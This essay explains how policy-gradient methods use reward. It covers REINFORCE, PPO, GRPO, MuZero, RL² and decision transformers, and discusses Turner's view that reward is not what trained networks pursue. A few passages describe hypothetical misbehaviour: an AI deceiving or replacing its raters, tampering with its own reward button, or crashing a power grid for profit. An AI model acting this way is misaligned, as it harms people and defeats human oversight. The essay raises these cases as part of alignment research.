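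$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action at step $t$ more likely in that state.
- $R(\tau)$ sets the size of the move. A negative reward reverses it.
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that the engineer chooses.
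- The sum covers every action in the episode, so they all get the same credit, including those that made no difference.

The environment's transition probabilities do not appear in the result, so the algorithm can train a network without a formula for the environment. The derivation neither requires the network to contain a model of the environment nor prevents it from containing one.

Suppose the cleaning robot is in the dirty kitchen and its policy chooses between "vacuum" and "move". The network gives each action a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. In this example the logits are themselves the weights, which keeps the arithmetic short. The policy happens to select "vacuum", the reward is 1, and the learning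 rate is 0.5.

With softmax, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is 1 minus its probability for its own logit, and minus the other action's probability for the other logit. Here that is 0.5 and −0.5, so the changes are

$$0.5 \times 1 \times (0.5,\; -0.5) = (0.25,\; -0.25)$$

and the new probability of "vacuum" is

$$\frac{e^{0.25}}{e^{0.25} + e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.62$$

A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.38. In a real network the logits depend on millions or billions of weights, and backpropagation calculates how much to change each one.

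The reward multiplies the update but is not used in the forward pass, which computes the logits from the observation. The next time the robot is in the dirty kitchen, its network receives the same camera image as before, but not the reward of 1, and outputs 0.25 and −0.25. The update also doesn't depend on the source of the reward, so a program reading a dirt sensor and a person pressing a button would change the weights identically if they gave the same reward for the same behaviour.

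Williams does describe the reward as "broadcast to all units in the net", and even treats each unit as a learning agent in its own right. But the broadcast comes after the network has produced its output, and each unit uses it only to change its weights. For a common type of unit that outputs either 0 or 1, the change is

$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\,(r - b)(y - p)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input arriving through weight $w_j$, $y$ is the unit's output, $p$ was its probability of outputting 1, and $b$ is a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward $r$. So it is true that the network "receives" the reward if this means that the learning rule uses it, and false if it means that the reward helps to determine the output.

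The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. In the robot example, suppose "move" earns 0. Without a baseline, half the updates are (0.25, −0.25) and half are zero, for an average of (0.125, −0.125). With a baseline of 0.5, "vacuum" counts as 0.5 and "move" as −0.5, and the update is (0.125, −0.125) whichever action the policy selects. Selecting "move" now makes it less likely, because its reward of 0 is below the baseline.

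### What PPO and group-based methods add

Most later methods replace the raw reward with an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Many get the average from a critic, a network trained to predict the future reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of experience. It maximises the average of

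$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds $\rho_t$ between its two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that began at 0.5 and did well gives no further push once its probability passes 0.6. The robot's first update would be the same as before, since $\rho_t$ starts at 1, but it takes the probability to 0.62, so a second pass over the same experience would add nothing.

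This limit makes it safe to reuse a batch several times. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. The second average was negative because the policy became much worse than random on one task.

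When engineers use PPO to train a language model on human preferences, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The reward model scores each completed answer, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a frozen reference model. Of the four networks Shen and colleagues count in this arrangement (the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model), only the policy writes the answers.

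Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with the critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. When only the final answer is scored, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the grader had awarded 10 points instead of 1, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers are correct, the only remaining gradient comes from the penalty for drifting.

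*APPO* (2026) summarises several of the many later variants, including REINFORCE++, which adds reward normalisation and PPO's penalties to REINFORCE without a critic, and DAPO, which changes the clipping and the sampling to keep training stable. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, uses GSPO, which also has no critic and calculates one length-adjusted probability ratio for each whole answer. To save time, the training system generates answers, scores them and updates the weights in parallel, so the reward for an answer may change weights up to five versions newer than the ones that produced the answer.

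All of these methods use the reward outside the policy's forward pass. Each changes how the training algorithm turns a reward into the number that multiplies the gradient, or which answers the algorithm trains on. *DeepSeekMath* calls that number the gradient coefficient and writes supervised training in the same form, with a coefficient of 1 for every token of a human-written text. REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline amounts to supervised training on the model's own successful answers, since the failures contribute nothing to the gradient. In both cases, the network takes in text and outputs probabilities, and the coefficient appears only in the code that changes its weights.

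### Designs in which reward reaches the network

Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that, as a general rule, training uses reward to select a model's parameters and never gives the reward to the model. This holds for the basic algorithms, but engineers can also build a system whose network takes rewards as input, or estimates them, before it acts.

| Design | What the network takes in or computes | When |
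|---|---|---|
| Plain policy network | Observations only | Reward affects it only through later weight updates |
| Policy with a value head | Observations, from which it also estimates future reward | In any forward pass that runs the value head |
| MuZero | Observations, from which it predicts rewards and values | While searching for its next action |
| RL² | The actual reward from the previous step | At the next step |
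| Decision transformer | A target for the total reward, set by the user | Before each action |
| Language model with scores in its context | A score written as text | From the moment the text appears |

**Value heads.** A critic can be a separate network, or it can be an extra output, called a value head, on the policy network. In the second case the policy and the value estimate share most of their layers. Schulman and colleagues give a combined objective for this arrangement:

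$$L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}})^2 + c_2\, S$$

The first term is the clipped PPO objective. The second penalises errors in the predicted value, and the third, $S$, rewards randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the second and third terms.

The second term trains the shared layers to carry information about future reward. Suppose the robot has one attempt at cleaning the kitchen, and the average reward is 8 if the floor is dirty and 0 if it is clean. The value head has to output approximately those values, so the shared layers must distinguish a dirty floor from a clean one. The policy can use the same information.

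One reader of Ringer's essay overstated the effect of sharing weights between the policy and the value function by arguing that it gives the policy all the information it needs about the reward for most practical purposes. A value estimate predicts how much reward will follow from a state, but it needn't identify what causes the reward or who assigns it. Showing that the policy's output depends on the estimate would also take an intervention. Many systems don't share weights in this way. Schulman and colleagues kept the two networks separate in their robot comparisons, *DeepSeekMath* describes the critic for a language model as typically another model of similar size, and GRPO has no critic.

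*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a system that learns to predict rewards and then plans with its predictions. One part of the network turns past observations into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. A third takes an internal state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. To choose an action, a search procedure chains these predictions together to explore possible futures, running 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games.

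During training, the algorithm adjusts MuZero's weights to make the predicted reward match the actual reward. When MuZero chooses an action, it uses the prediction. Ringer suggested, while inviting correction, that the search favours plans that score well on the learned value function rather than plans that get high reward. A reader wondered whether predicted rewards also count. They do, because MuZero uses its estimates of reward, value and policy at each point in the search. The complete system therefore selects actions partly by the reward it predicts, as AIXI does. But MuZero's predictions are learned, and freezing the weights fixes them. If someone then changed a game's scoring rules, the search would still use predictions learned under the old rules.

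As with AlphaZero, MuZero's network alone defines a different policy from the network with search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) calls the network's own policy the policy prior. In Atari games, MuZero performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves from the policy network alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. So a statement about what MuZero's search maximises doesn't automatically apply to its network.

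Its internal states also have the form of a Markov decision process, but nothing in training requires them to match the real states of the game. They only have to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. Even here, where the engineers built the formalism's structure into the network, the structure leaves open what the states represent. (Many Atari games also draw the score on the screen, so an image can carry information about reward into a network that has no special input for it.)

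**RL²** (pronounced "RL squared"), a 2016 design, makes the reward an ordinary input to the network. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the episode ended. It keeps its memory over several episodes of the same task. Suppose each task has two levers and only one gives a reward. After training on many such tasks, the network can learn which lever to pull while its weights stay frozen. If it pulls one and receives a reward of 0, it can switch to the other.

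During training, the reward is therefore both an input to the network and a multiplier on the update. An engineer could separate these roles by feeding the network the reward with its sign reversed while still using the true reward for the updates. Training would then favour a network that repeats actions followed by low inputs. The network would learn to use the input as evidence about which action to take, so even a network that receives its reward as an input would not automatically act to increase that input.

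A decision transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recordings of past behaviour. For each moment in a recording, the training code calculates how much reward was still to come, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from that amount and the history so far. To use the network, someone enters the total reward they want and subtracts each reward as it arrives.

Suppose some of the recorded robots went to the kitchen and cleaned it, earning −1 + 10 = 9, and others stayed in the hall and earned 0. Given a target of 9, the network should output "move". Moving earns −1, so the target becomes 10, and the network should then output "vacuum". Given a target of 0 at the start, it should stay in the hall. Ringer accepts that decision transformers get reward, but classes them with models that imitate data rather than with systems that want something. The example supports this, since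 the network matches a low target as readily as a high one.

A language model can receive a score as part of its text. A model writing a program may run a set of tests, read that 7 out of 10 passed, and revise its code before the episode ends. A prompt may also include earlier attempts with their marks, or the rubric that a grader will apply. The model needs no special input for this, and its training text already contains many examples of marks and test results and how people respond to them.

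The score in the text may not be the reward that changes the weights. The reward may come from separate tests that the model never reads, or there may be no reward because the model is already in use. In the multi-turn training described earlier, the engineers also exclude the environment's text from the quantity they minimise, so the model can use a test result without being directly trained to predict it.

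### Reward as a calculation and as a function

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss or to increase the reward. Turner distinguishes two things that people call a loss function, and applies the same distinction to reward. The physical loss is the series of calculations that a computer carries out during training, and only these calculations can change the network's weights. The mathematical loss is the idealised function that assigns a number to every possible output, and it is what theorems describe. "The loss function updated my network" refers to the calculations, while "the loss function is smooth" refers to the mathematical function.

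A fault can make the reward a program returns differ from the reward function it implements. A cleaning robot's designer may write a function that gives 10 for turning a dirty kitchen into a clean one, and implement it with a program that reads a dirt sensor. If a leaf covers the sensor, the program may return 10 while the floor is still dirty. The function on paper assigns 0 to that outcome, but the training algorithm uses the 10, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat what it just did.

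Even when everything works, the computer calculates rewards only for behaviour that occurs, whereas a mathematical reward function has a value for every state and action. Suppose the designer's function gives 100 for opening the kitchen window, so the optimal policy opens it, but the policy being trained never happens to try. REINFORCE then changes the weights exactly as it would if opening the window were worth nothing, because the value of 100 is never used in a calculation. One therefore can't infer a trained network's behaviour from the policy that maximises the reward function.

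The distinction also makes "the agent wants low loss" ambiguous. Turner observes that it could describe a system that tries to keep the loss value stored in the computer's memory small, or one that tries to predict the correct answers. The two would behave differently if they could overwrite that value. In both cases, the wanting would have to be part of how the network chooses its outputs, which is separate from the loss calculation that updates the weights.

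### Breeding dogs and giving them biscuits

Ringer explains the difference between selecting a model and rewarding it with two ways of getting a dog to sit. In the first, the owner gives the dog a biscuit each time it sits. The dog likes biscuits and learns how to get more. In the second, someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. Ringer argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is more like breeding. If a model were conscious, it would wake in an environment with no memories, act, fall unconscious, and then wake slightly altered.

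The comparison corrects a mistake in the biscuit story, which assumes that the learner already likes the reward. REINFORCE doesn't require this, because its update works on any network with differentiable action probabilities. The comparison also changes how we should describe deception, because if people approve of a misleading answer without knowing better, training makes such answers more likely whether or not the model was trying to win approval.

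But breeding is a poor model of the update itself. A breeder chooses among whole animals that already differ, while gradient descent, as Ringer's own list of steps says, alters the parameters of a single model. The alteration also depends on what happened inside it. In Williams's rule for a single unit, a weight whose input was 0 during a trial doesn't change, however large the reward. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who operates on the same dog after every trial, strengthening the connections that made it sit. Training therefore acts on the particular calculations that led to the rewarded behaviour, which a breeder cannot do. (Evolutionary algorithms, which score many altered copies of a network and keep the best, are much closer to breeding.)

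The comparison also leaves out networks that receive the reward as an input. A reader of the essay noted that a designer can give the reward to the model as well as use it to modify the model, though common methods only do the latter. RL² does both, and its network keeps its memory between episodes.

The comparison does not support Ringer's conclusion that, because a model doesn't see the reward, any goal it learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward. A network could in principle predict how a grader will score its output and choose output that will score well, just as a student can work for an exam mark before anyone has awarded it. Whether a network does this depends on what training has built into its weights.

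## Is the boundary in the formalism also a boundary in the network's picture of the world?

Every Markov decision process has an agent on one side and an environment on the other, and *Embedded Agency* finds similar dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency. It is tempting to conclude that a network trained under such a theory will share them. The case against this conclusion has four premises:

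1. The agent-environment boundary is part of how designers describe a training loop.
2. A network's architecture, its starting weights, the data it receives and the updates the training algorithm makes together fix its final weights.
3. Designers can usually describe the same architecture, data and updates with the boundary in a different place, or with no boundary at all.
4. What a network represents depends on its weights and its current input.

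The boundary alone therefore does not show that the network represents itself as outside the world. The network may still do so for some other reason.

The first premise is false of AIXI, because AIXI reasons with the same equation that separates it from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues show that this separation matters for idealised agents of this kind. They take a mixture of hypotheses about whole universes, extract the environment that each universe implies, and give each environment its universe's starting weight. The new mixture is not equivalent to the original, in which the agent's own actions count as evidence about which universe it is in. For a policy network, the boundary is a label that designers put on a loop of code and hardware. The cable from the robot's camera is a physical part of the robot, but the designers chose to call everything beyond it "the environment".

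Under the second premise, a decision about the boundary can affect the weights, but only by changing what the computer does. For example, when engineers exclude the environment's tokens from the training loss, they do it with a line of code that changes the updates.

The third premise has good support for many algorithms. Jiang gives the example of an algorithm that learns to predict future reward from recorded experience. It uses states and actions only as inputs to the function it is training, and that function returns the same number for each recorded step wherever anyone draws the boundary. Tree search is an exception because it repeatedly returns a game to a saved state, and the programmer's choice of boundary changes the computation by determining what the program saves. Replaying a move always gives the same result if the saved state includes the game's random number generator, but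 can give different results if it includes only the history of observations and actions.

One might object that moving a boundary still leaves a boundary somewhere. But a designer can also remove it. Once the policy is fixed, averaging over its actions gives a description with no actions in it:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

If the cleaning robot's policy selects "move" half the time when the robot is in the hall and the kitchen is dirty, the new description gives that state a 0.5 probability of changing to "robot in the dirty kitchen" and a 0.5 probability of staying the same. The whole training run can be described the same way if the state also includes the weights and the training code. Both descriptions are of the same network, so if the usual formalism were evidence that the network represents itself as separate from the world, this one would be equally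 good evidence that it doesn't.

### Moving a limit on motor commands

Motors have a maximum speed, but the policies that control them often sample commands from a bell curve, which has no maximum. Engineers usually add a few lines of code, called a wrapper, that clip each command to the allowed range. Gymnasium, a software library of reinforcement learning environments, includes such a wrapper. In Gymnasium's example, a simulated hopping robot receives the commands 5, −2 and 0 for its three motors and carries out 1, −1 and 0.

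The wrapper can count as part of the environment or part of the agent. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual justification for clipping, which is to treat it as part of the environment:

$$p'(s' \mid b, s) = p(s' \mid \mathrm{clip}(b), s)$$

Here $b$ is the number the policy chose, $p$ describes how the original environment responds, and $p'$ describes the environment with the wrapper included. In practice, nobody builds this second decision process, because the program can just clip the number.

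Suppose the cleaning robot's motor accepts speeds from −1 to 1. The network outputs 0.8 as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy samples 1.3 from it. The wrapper clips this to 1, and the reward is 1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the centre is the sampled speed's distance from the centre divided by the squared standard deviation, which is (1.3 − 0.8) / 0.25 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, REINFORCE moves the centre from 0.8 to 1.0.

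| | Clipping belongs to the environment | Clipping belongs to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Any number | −1 to 1 |
| Action at this step | 1.3 | 1 |
| Policy | A bell curve | A bell curve with its tails piled up at −1 and 1 |
| Best action, if full speed is best | Anything from 1 upwards | Exactly 1 |
| Centre output by the network | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Centre after the update | 1.0 | 1.0 |

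Moving the boundary changes the first four rows but not the last two. The computer performs the same operations in both cases, so every weight ends up the same.

Thinking of the clip as part of the agent can, however, suggest different code. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, observe that engineers usually calculate the update as if no clipping had happened. In the example, choices of 1.05 and 1.8 then give gradients of 1 and 4, although the motor runs at full speed both times. Fujita and Maeda replace the probability of the exact number with the probability of any number beyond the limit. The gradient is then about 2.14 for every choice above 1, which is the average of the old gradients for those choices. They prove that their gradient estimate has the same average as the usual one and less random variation, and in their experiments the method generally improved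 learning.

A robot trained this way will have different weights, because the engineers have changed the update rule. They could have made the same change while still describing the clip as part of the environment. Neither rule gives the network information about whether the wrapper is part of itself.

### Changing what the network observes

The result is different if the engineers change the network's inputs, for example by adding a sensor that reports how fast the motor actually ran. A network with a memory of its commands can then learn that commands of 1.3 and 1.8 both produce a speed of 1, and can detect if the limit falls as the motor wears out. Without the sensor, it might have to infer this from the camera or be unable to learn it at all. The sensor changes the data, so the second premise implies that adding it can change the weights.

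Likewise, an Atari program runs the same way whether its designers count the shrinking of the images as part of the agent or the environment, though shrinking them may affect the program a great deal.

Jiang shows that in an extreme case, demonstrations from an optimal policy can be completely useless to a learner that observes less than the demonstrator. Jiang's discussion is about networks that learn to copy the moves of a tree search. The search may be able to save and restore the random number generator, so its choices can in effect depend on how each gamble will turn out, while the network's only input is the screen. For example, an expert that can see through doors might go straight to dirt that is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. A robot copying the expert from the hall would see it go left half the time and right half the time, and would learn to choose at random.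 The robot might never learn to use a dirt sensor first, because the expert never needs to.

A network's inputs therefore limit what it can learn about itself, whatever the designer calls the source of those inputs.

### Whether learning systems are dualists by default

Some people expect trained networks to be dualists for reasons that don't depend on the formalism. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) argues that machine learning algorithms are already "Cartesian dualists" about themselves. If the training data includes facts about the algorithm, the algorithm looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. Maxwell imagines a powerful system that only makes predictions. Its model of the world might include a machine that makes accurate predictions, but the system would not treat that machine as itself unless someone wrote special code for this.

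The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that training tends to favour simple models. A system that had to predict its own behaviour could store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in a description of that machinery. Using the machinery for both purposes would be simpler, and would connect the description to the system itself. Maxwell answered that a network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't make anyone a neuroscientist. Hubinger acknowledged that the argument applies only if modelling itself helps the network fit the data. In that case, the argument offers a plausible way for a self-model to form without special code.

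Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that the outcome depends on how the system trains. If it trains on a fixed set of past questions and answers, its predictions can't affect the data, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably end up dualistic. If it predicts real-world events and trains on what happens next, its predictions can influence the results, so training should favour a system that takes its own influence into account. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which the post wasn't about. The dualistic default that Maxwell describes is therefore much less secure for policy networks.

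But a system can also adapt to its own influence without representing it. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, gives an example with two outcomes, A and B. If the system predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. None of the system's hypotheses allow for its predictions having an effect, and it predicts each outcome about as often as it expects that outcome to occur. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it starts to predict B slightly more often. This continues until it always predicts B. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the system had learned that its predictions affect the outcome.

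A dualistic picture could also be temporary. One reader of Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) argued that a system trying to explain its observations will add itself to its model of the world if that helps, provided it is capable enough and survives the learning process. The reader pointed out that people seem to start life as intuitive dualists, yet learn that injuries and drugs affect their minds. It is reasonable to expect this of a system that keeps learning from varied evidence, but less so of a network trained on a narrow task and then frozen.

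### What a dualistic network would represent

A Cartesian world model is a formal version of the picture a dualistic system would have. Alignment researchers designed it to describe how an agent might model itself, whereas a Markov decision process describes the problem the agent faces. It contains environmental states, internal states, observations and actions, connected by four functions:

- **execute** takes an environmental state and an action and gives the next environmental state;
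- **observe** takes that new state and the action and gives an observation;
- **orient** takes the observation and the old internal state and gives a new internal state;
- **decide** takes an internal state and gives an action.

The basic model leaves out "decide", and adding it gives the agent a model of its own decision-making. The model is dualist because neither "orient" nor "decide" takes the environmental state as an input. The world can therefore affect the agent's mind only through what the agent observes, so the model can't represent direct physical effects on the mind, such as those of a blow to the head.

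Many networks, such as one that turns camera images directly into motor commands, may represent neither themselves nor a boundary around themselves. Maxwell's word "dualist" covers systems that have no special awareness of themselves, but a network with a Cartesian world model represents itself as separate from the world. Failing to find an embedded self-model in a network therefore does not show that it has a dualistic one.

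One could test the cleaning robot by giving it two routes to the kitchen. One crosses a wet patch that makes a robot's wheels slip for the rest of the day. The other passes a strong magnet that corrupts a robot's computer, so that it selects actions at random for the rest of the day. The robot has observed other robots taking both routes but has taken neither itself, and on average the two kinds of damage reduced the other robots' reward by the same amount.

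A network with a Cartesian world model could predict that its wheels would slip, because wheels belong to the environment, and that the magnet would damage other robots. But it would predict that its own choices would stay as good as before, so it should prefer the magnet. A network that represented its choices as coming from a computer like those in the other robots should have no such preference.

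The researchers would first have to check that the network could predict what the magnet does to other robots and could tell which robot was its own. Otherwise the network might prefer the magnet only because it lacked this knowledge. Avoiding the magnet would be weaker evidence, since the network could have learned that robots that pass magnets earn little reward without representing why. "Agents Over Cartesian World Models" makes a similar point about goals. More than one goal can almost always explain the same behaviour, so finding out what an agent values may require looking at its internal workings.

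Researchers could also test this with an intervention. They could look for a pattern of activations that represents a corrupted computer when the network observes another robot, then insert it while the network is choosing a route for its own robot. They could do the same with a pattern for slipping wheels. If the wheel pattern changed the network's plans for its own robot, but the computer pattern changed only its predictions about other robots, that would be good evidence of a dualistic picture.

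### Calling the network an agent or a policy

The word "agent" can make the dualistic reading seem more natural than it is. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner compares using the word for a trained network to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" during an investigation. He recommends the neutral word "policy". If researchers found that a network chose its actions by searching several steps ahead for outcomes with more diamonds, "agentic" would be a fair description. Turner accepts that some evidence suggests reinforcement learning produces such networks. For example, human brains seem to do something like reinforcement learning, and people sometimes pursue goals.

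A reviewer commenting beneath the essay agrees that Turner has a valid point but thinks he takes it too far. The reviewer offers two definitions of an agent. Under the first, an agent learns a model of its environment, uses the model to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plan. Under the second, an agent pursues a goal effectively in environments it doesn't know in advance. The learning algorithm fits both definitions better than the trained policy does, since the algorithm explores an unfamiliar environment, produces a policy as its plan, and runs it. The case is strongest for a system that keeps learning while in use, and weaker for one whose training ends before use.

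According to the reviewer, a trained policy qualifies as an agent only if it learns from feedback while its weights stay fixed, as the RL² network does. So Turner and the reviewer agree on the main point, that one has to examine a trained network to know whether it is an agent.

### Agency and the observer's choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that no system is an agent independently of how an observer chooses to describe it. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

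- **It has a boundary.** A person using a stick may count as one system with the stick or without it.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be. But whether a causal model identifies something as an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- **It has a goal.** One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all.
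- **It adapts.** A fixed policy responds differently to different states, but always in the same way to the same state, so it is adaptive by one standard and not by another.

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a reference frame to later work. They also leave open how to choose a good frame. One option they mention is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, which would make the choice less arbitrary.

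Their argument supports the premise that the boundary belongs to the description, but it doesn't make what a network contains a matter of choice. Two people can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent and still agree about the temperature at which it turns on the heating. They could also disagree about whether the robot's battery is part of the agent and still agree about what happened when they inserted a pattern of activations into the network.

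The observer's choice does matter when a researcher asks whether a network represents "itself", because the researcher has to say whether that means the weights, the running program or the robot's body. A network could represent the robot's body as a vulnerable object in the world without representing that its outputs depend on a computer.

### A split between the model and its software

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" in a different sense, to describe a way of building systems around language models. The model produces text, including plans and commands. Separate software, the runtime, assembles the model's prompt, carries out its commands with tools such as a search engine, and adds the results to the text for the model's next turn. The runtime also enforces permissions, manages the system's memory, and controls when the system retries a failed step or stops. The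 model receives information about these rules only when the runtime writes it into the text.

The paper compares this arrangement with the brain, where the parts that predict are closely connected to the parts that control muscles and store memories. It names the split after Descartes's division of mind and body, but states that it makes no claim about minds or metaphysics. The split can exist whether the model learned by predicting text, by reinforcement learning or by both.

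Unlike the boundary in a Markov decision process, this split is part of how the system is built, and changing it can change what the system does. Relabelling the motor's clipping code, by contrast, leaves the system unchanged. Even a superficial change to the format of the prompt or the memory can alter how the same model behaves on the same task. Training can also move the split. If developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on long tasks with tools, the model may learn when to stop or how to recover from an error. The runtime then no longer needs rules for this, and some of the control has moved into the weights.

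The boundary between agent and environment doesn't determine how the model represents itself. A prompt could include the source code of the model's runtime, and a capable model could use that code to predict that the runtime will stop it after three failed attempts. The model would then represent the software that controls it, even though it exchanges only text with that software.

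## If reward shapes a network, can the network still pursue reward?

A network that can represent the software around it could also represent the program or person that scores its output, but it wouldn't necessarily choose its behaviour to get a high score. Training uses reward as a multiplier on weight updates. The resulting network might pursue reward, the task the designers had in mind, or something else that accompanied both during training, or it might have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

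### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of the systems that reinforcement learning produces. He later clarified that he meant systems trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He agreed that AIXI maximises reward, but doubted that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

Turner's main example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press triggers a weight update. At those moments the network is probably processing images of rubbish and bins, so Turner expects the updates to strengthen calculations such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Suppose the robot later learns how the button works and could press it itself. Pressing it would trigger an update that made the robot more likely to press it again. But the calculations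 that determine its actions favour putting rubbish in bins, and a robot that spent its time at the button would bin less rubbish. Turner therefore sees no reason to expect it to press the button for the sake of reward.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always comes with reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. If the robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the building, then training favours approaching red objects as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their goal.

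Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest expected return. Turner objects that their conditions don't hold in the real world. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a person learned this way and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually pass back to the state of being at home, and the person would travel to take it. Real systems learn from what they try, and they can't try everything, because a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

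In a later review of the essay, Turner separated three claims:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained system tries to maximise.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly try to optimise the reward signal.

The claim about definitions follows from how the update works, and no experiment could overturn it. The claim about reward functions is also conceptual. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws. The treat helps produce the right behaviour later, and Turner thinks of reward in the same way. One critic replied that "objective" is a loose enough word to cover this use of reward, so part of the dispute is verbal. The claim about whether trained systems will pursue the reward signal, however,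 is a prediction about what their weights compute, and it could be false even if both conceptual claims are true.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already distinguished the developers, the training system and the agents it produces, and described rewards as information for the training system, not as something of value to the agents. For example, when DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games that keep score on different scales, the researchers couldn't add the scores together as if they all measured the same good. They had to keep adjusting the scores to provide useful learning signals. Drexler still thought reinforcement learning could be dangerous. A system that trained with internet access to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, for instance, might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

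### Who had made the mistake

Turner believed that many researchers assumed reward maximisation by definition, and he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" as an example. The list, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also publishes as *AGI Ruin*, only partly supports his claim. In item 16, Yudkowsky writes that even very thorough training on an exact loss function doesn't make an AI represent that function internally and pursue it. In item 18, he discusses an AI that maximises its reward signal, but only as a possibility, and argues that it could get its reward by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it.

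Item 19 comes closer to what Turner criticised. Yudkowsky writes that current methods, so far as they work at all, are designed only to align a system with functions of its sense data and rewards. Turner answers that nobody knows how to make a system care about its reward signal either. They disagree about what training can reliably achieve, but Yudkowsky doesn't argue that trained systems pursue reward by definition.

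The charge against Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is based on Turner's account of a talk Bengio gave. Turner took one of the slides on reinforcement learning to mean that trained policies will, by default, maximise reward even in unfamiliar situations. When Turner challenged this, Bengio disagreed with him but later seemed to back down, so Turner was unsure what Bengio believed. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for policies with high reward, which is true. Turner thought this unlikely because the next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced agents will interfere with how they receive reward.

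Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that he had once corrected his own thinking in a similar way. But he thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and had overestimated how many people made the mistake, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. Ngo suggested first looking for ways other people's statements were consistent with the point. Hubinger agreed that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake, but thought most serious ones understood the distinction by 2022. He and his colleagues had stated explicitly in a paper three years earlier that nobody knew how to train a system to optimise a specified reward function.

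Turner answered that people who call the point obvious often write as if they hadn't absorbed it. One reader of his essay insisted that reinforcement learning agents optimise reward by definition, but explained that they do it by changing their behaviour over many trials. That explanation describes the network together with its training algorithm, so it is compatible with Turner's claim about the network alone.

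### A network that learned to run to the right

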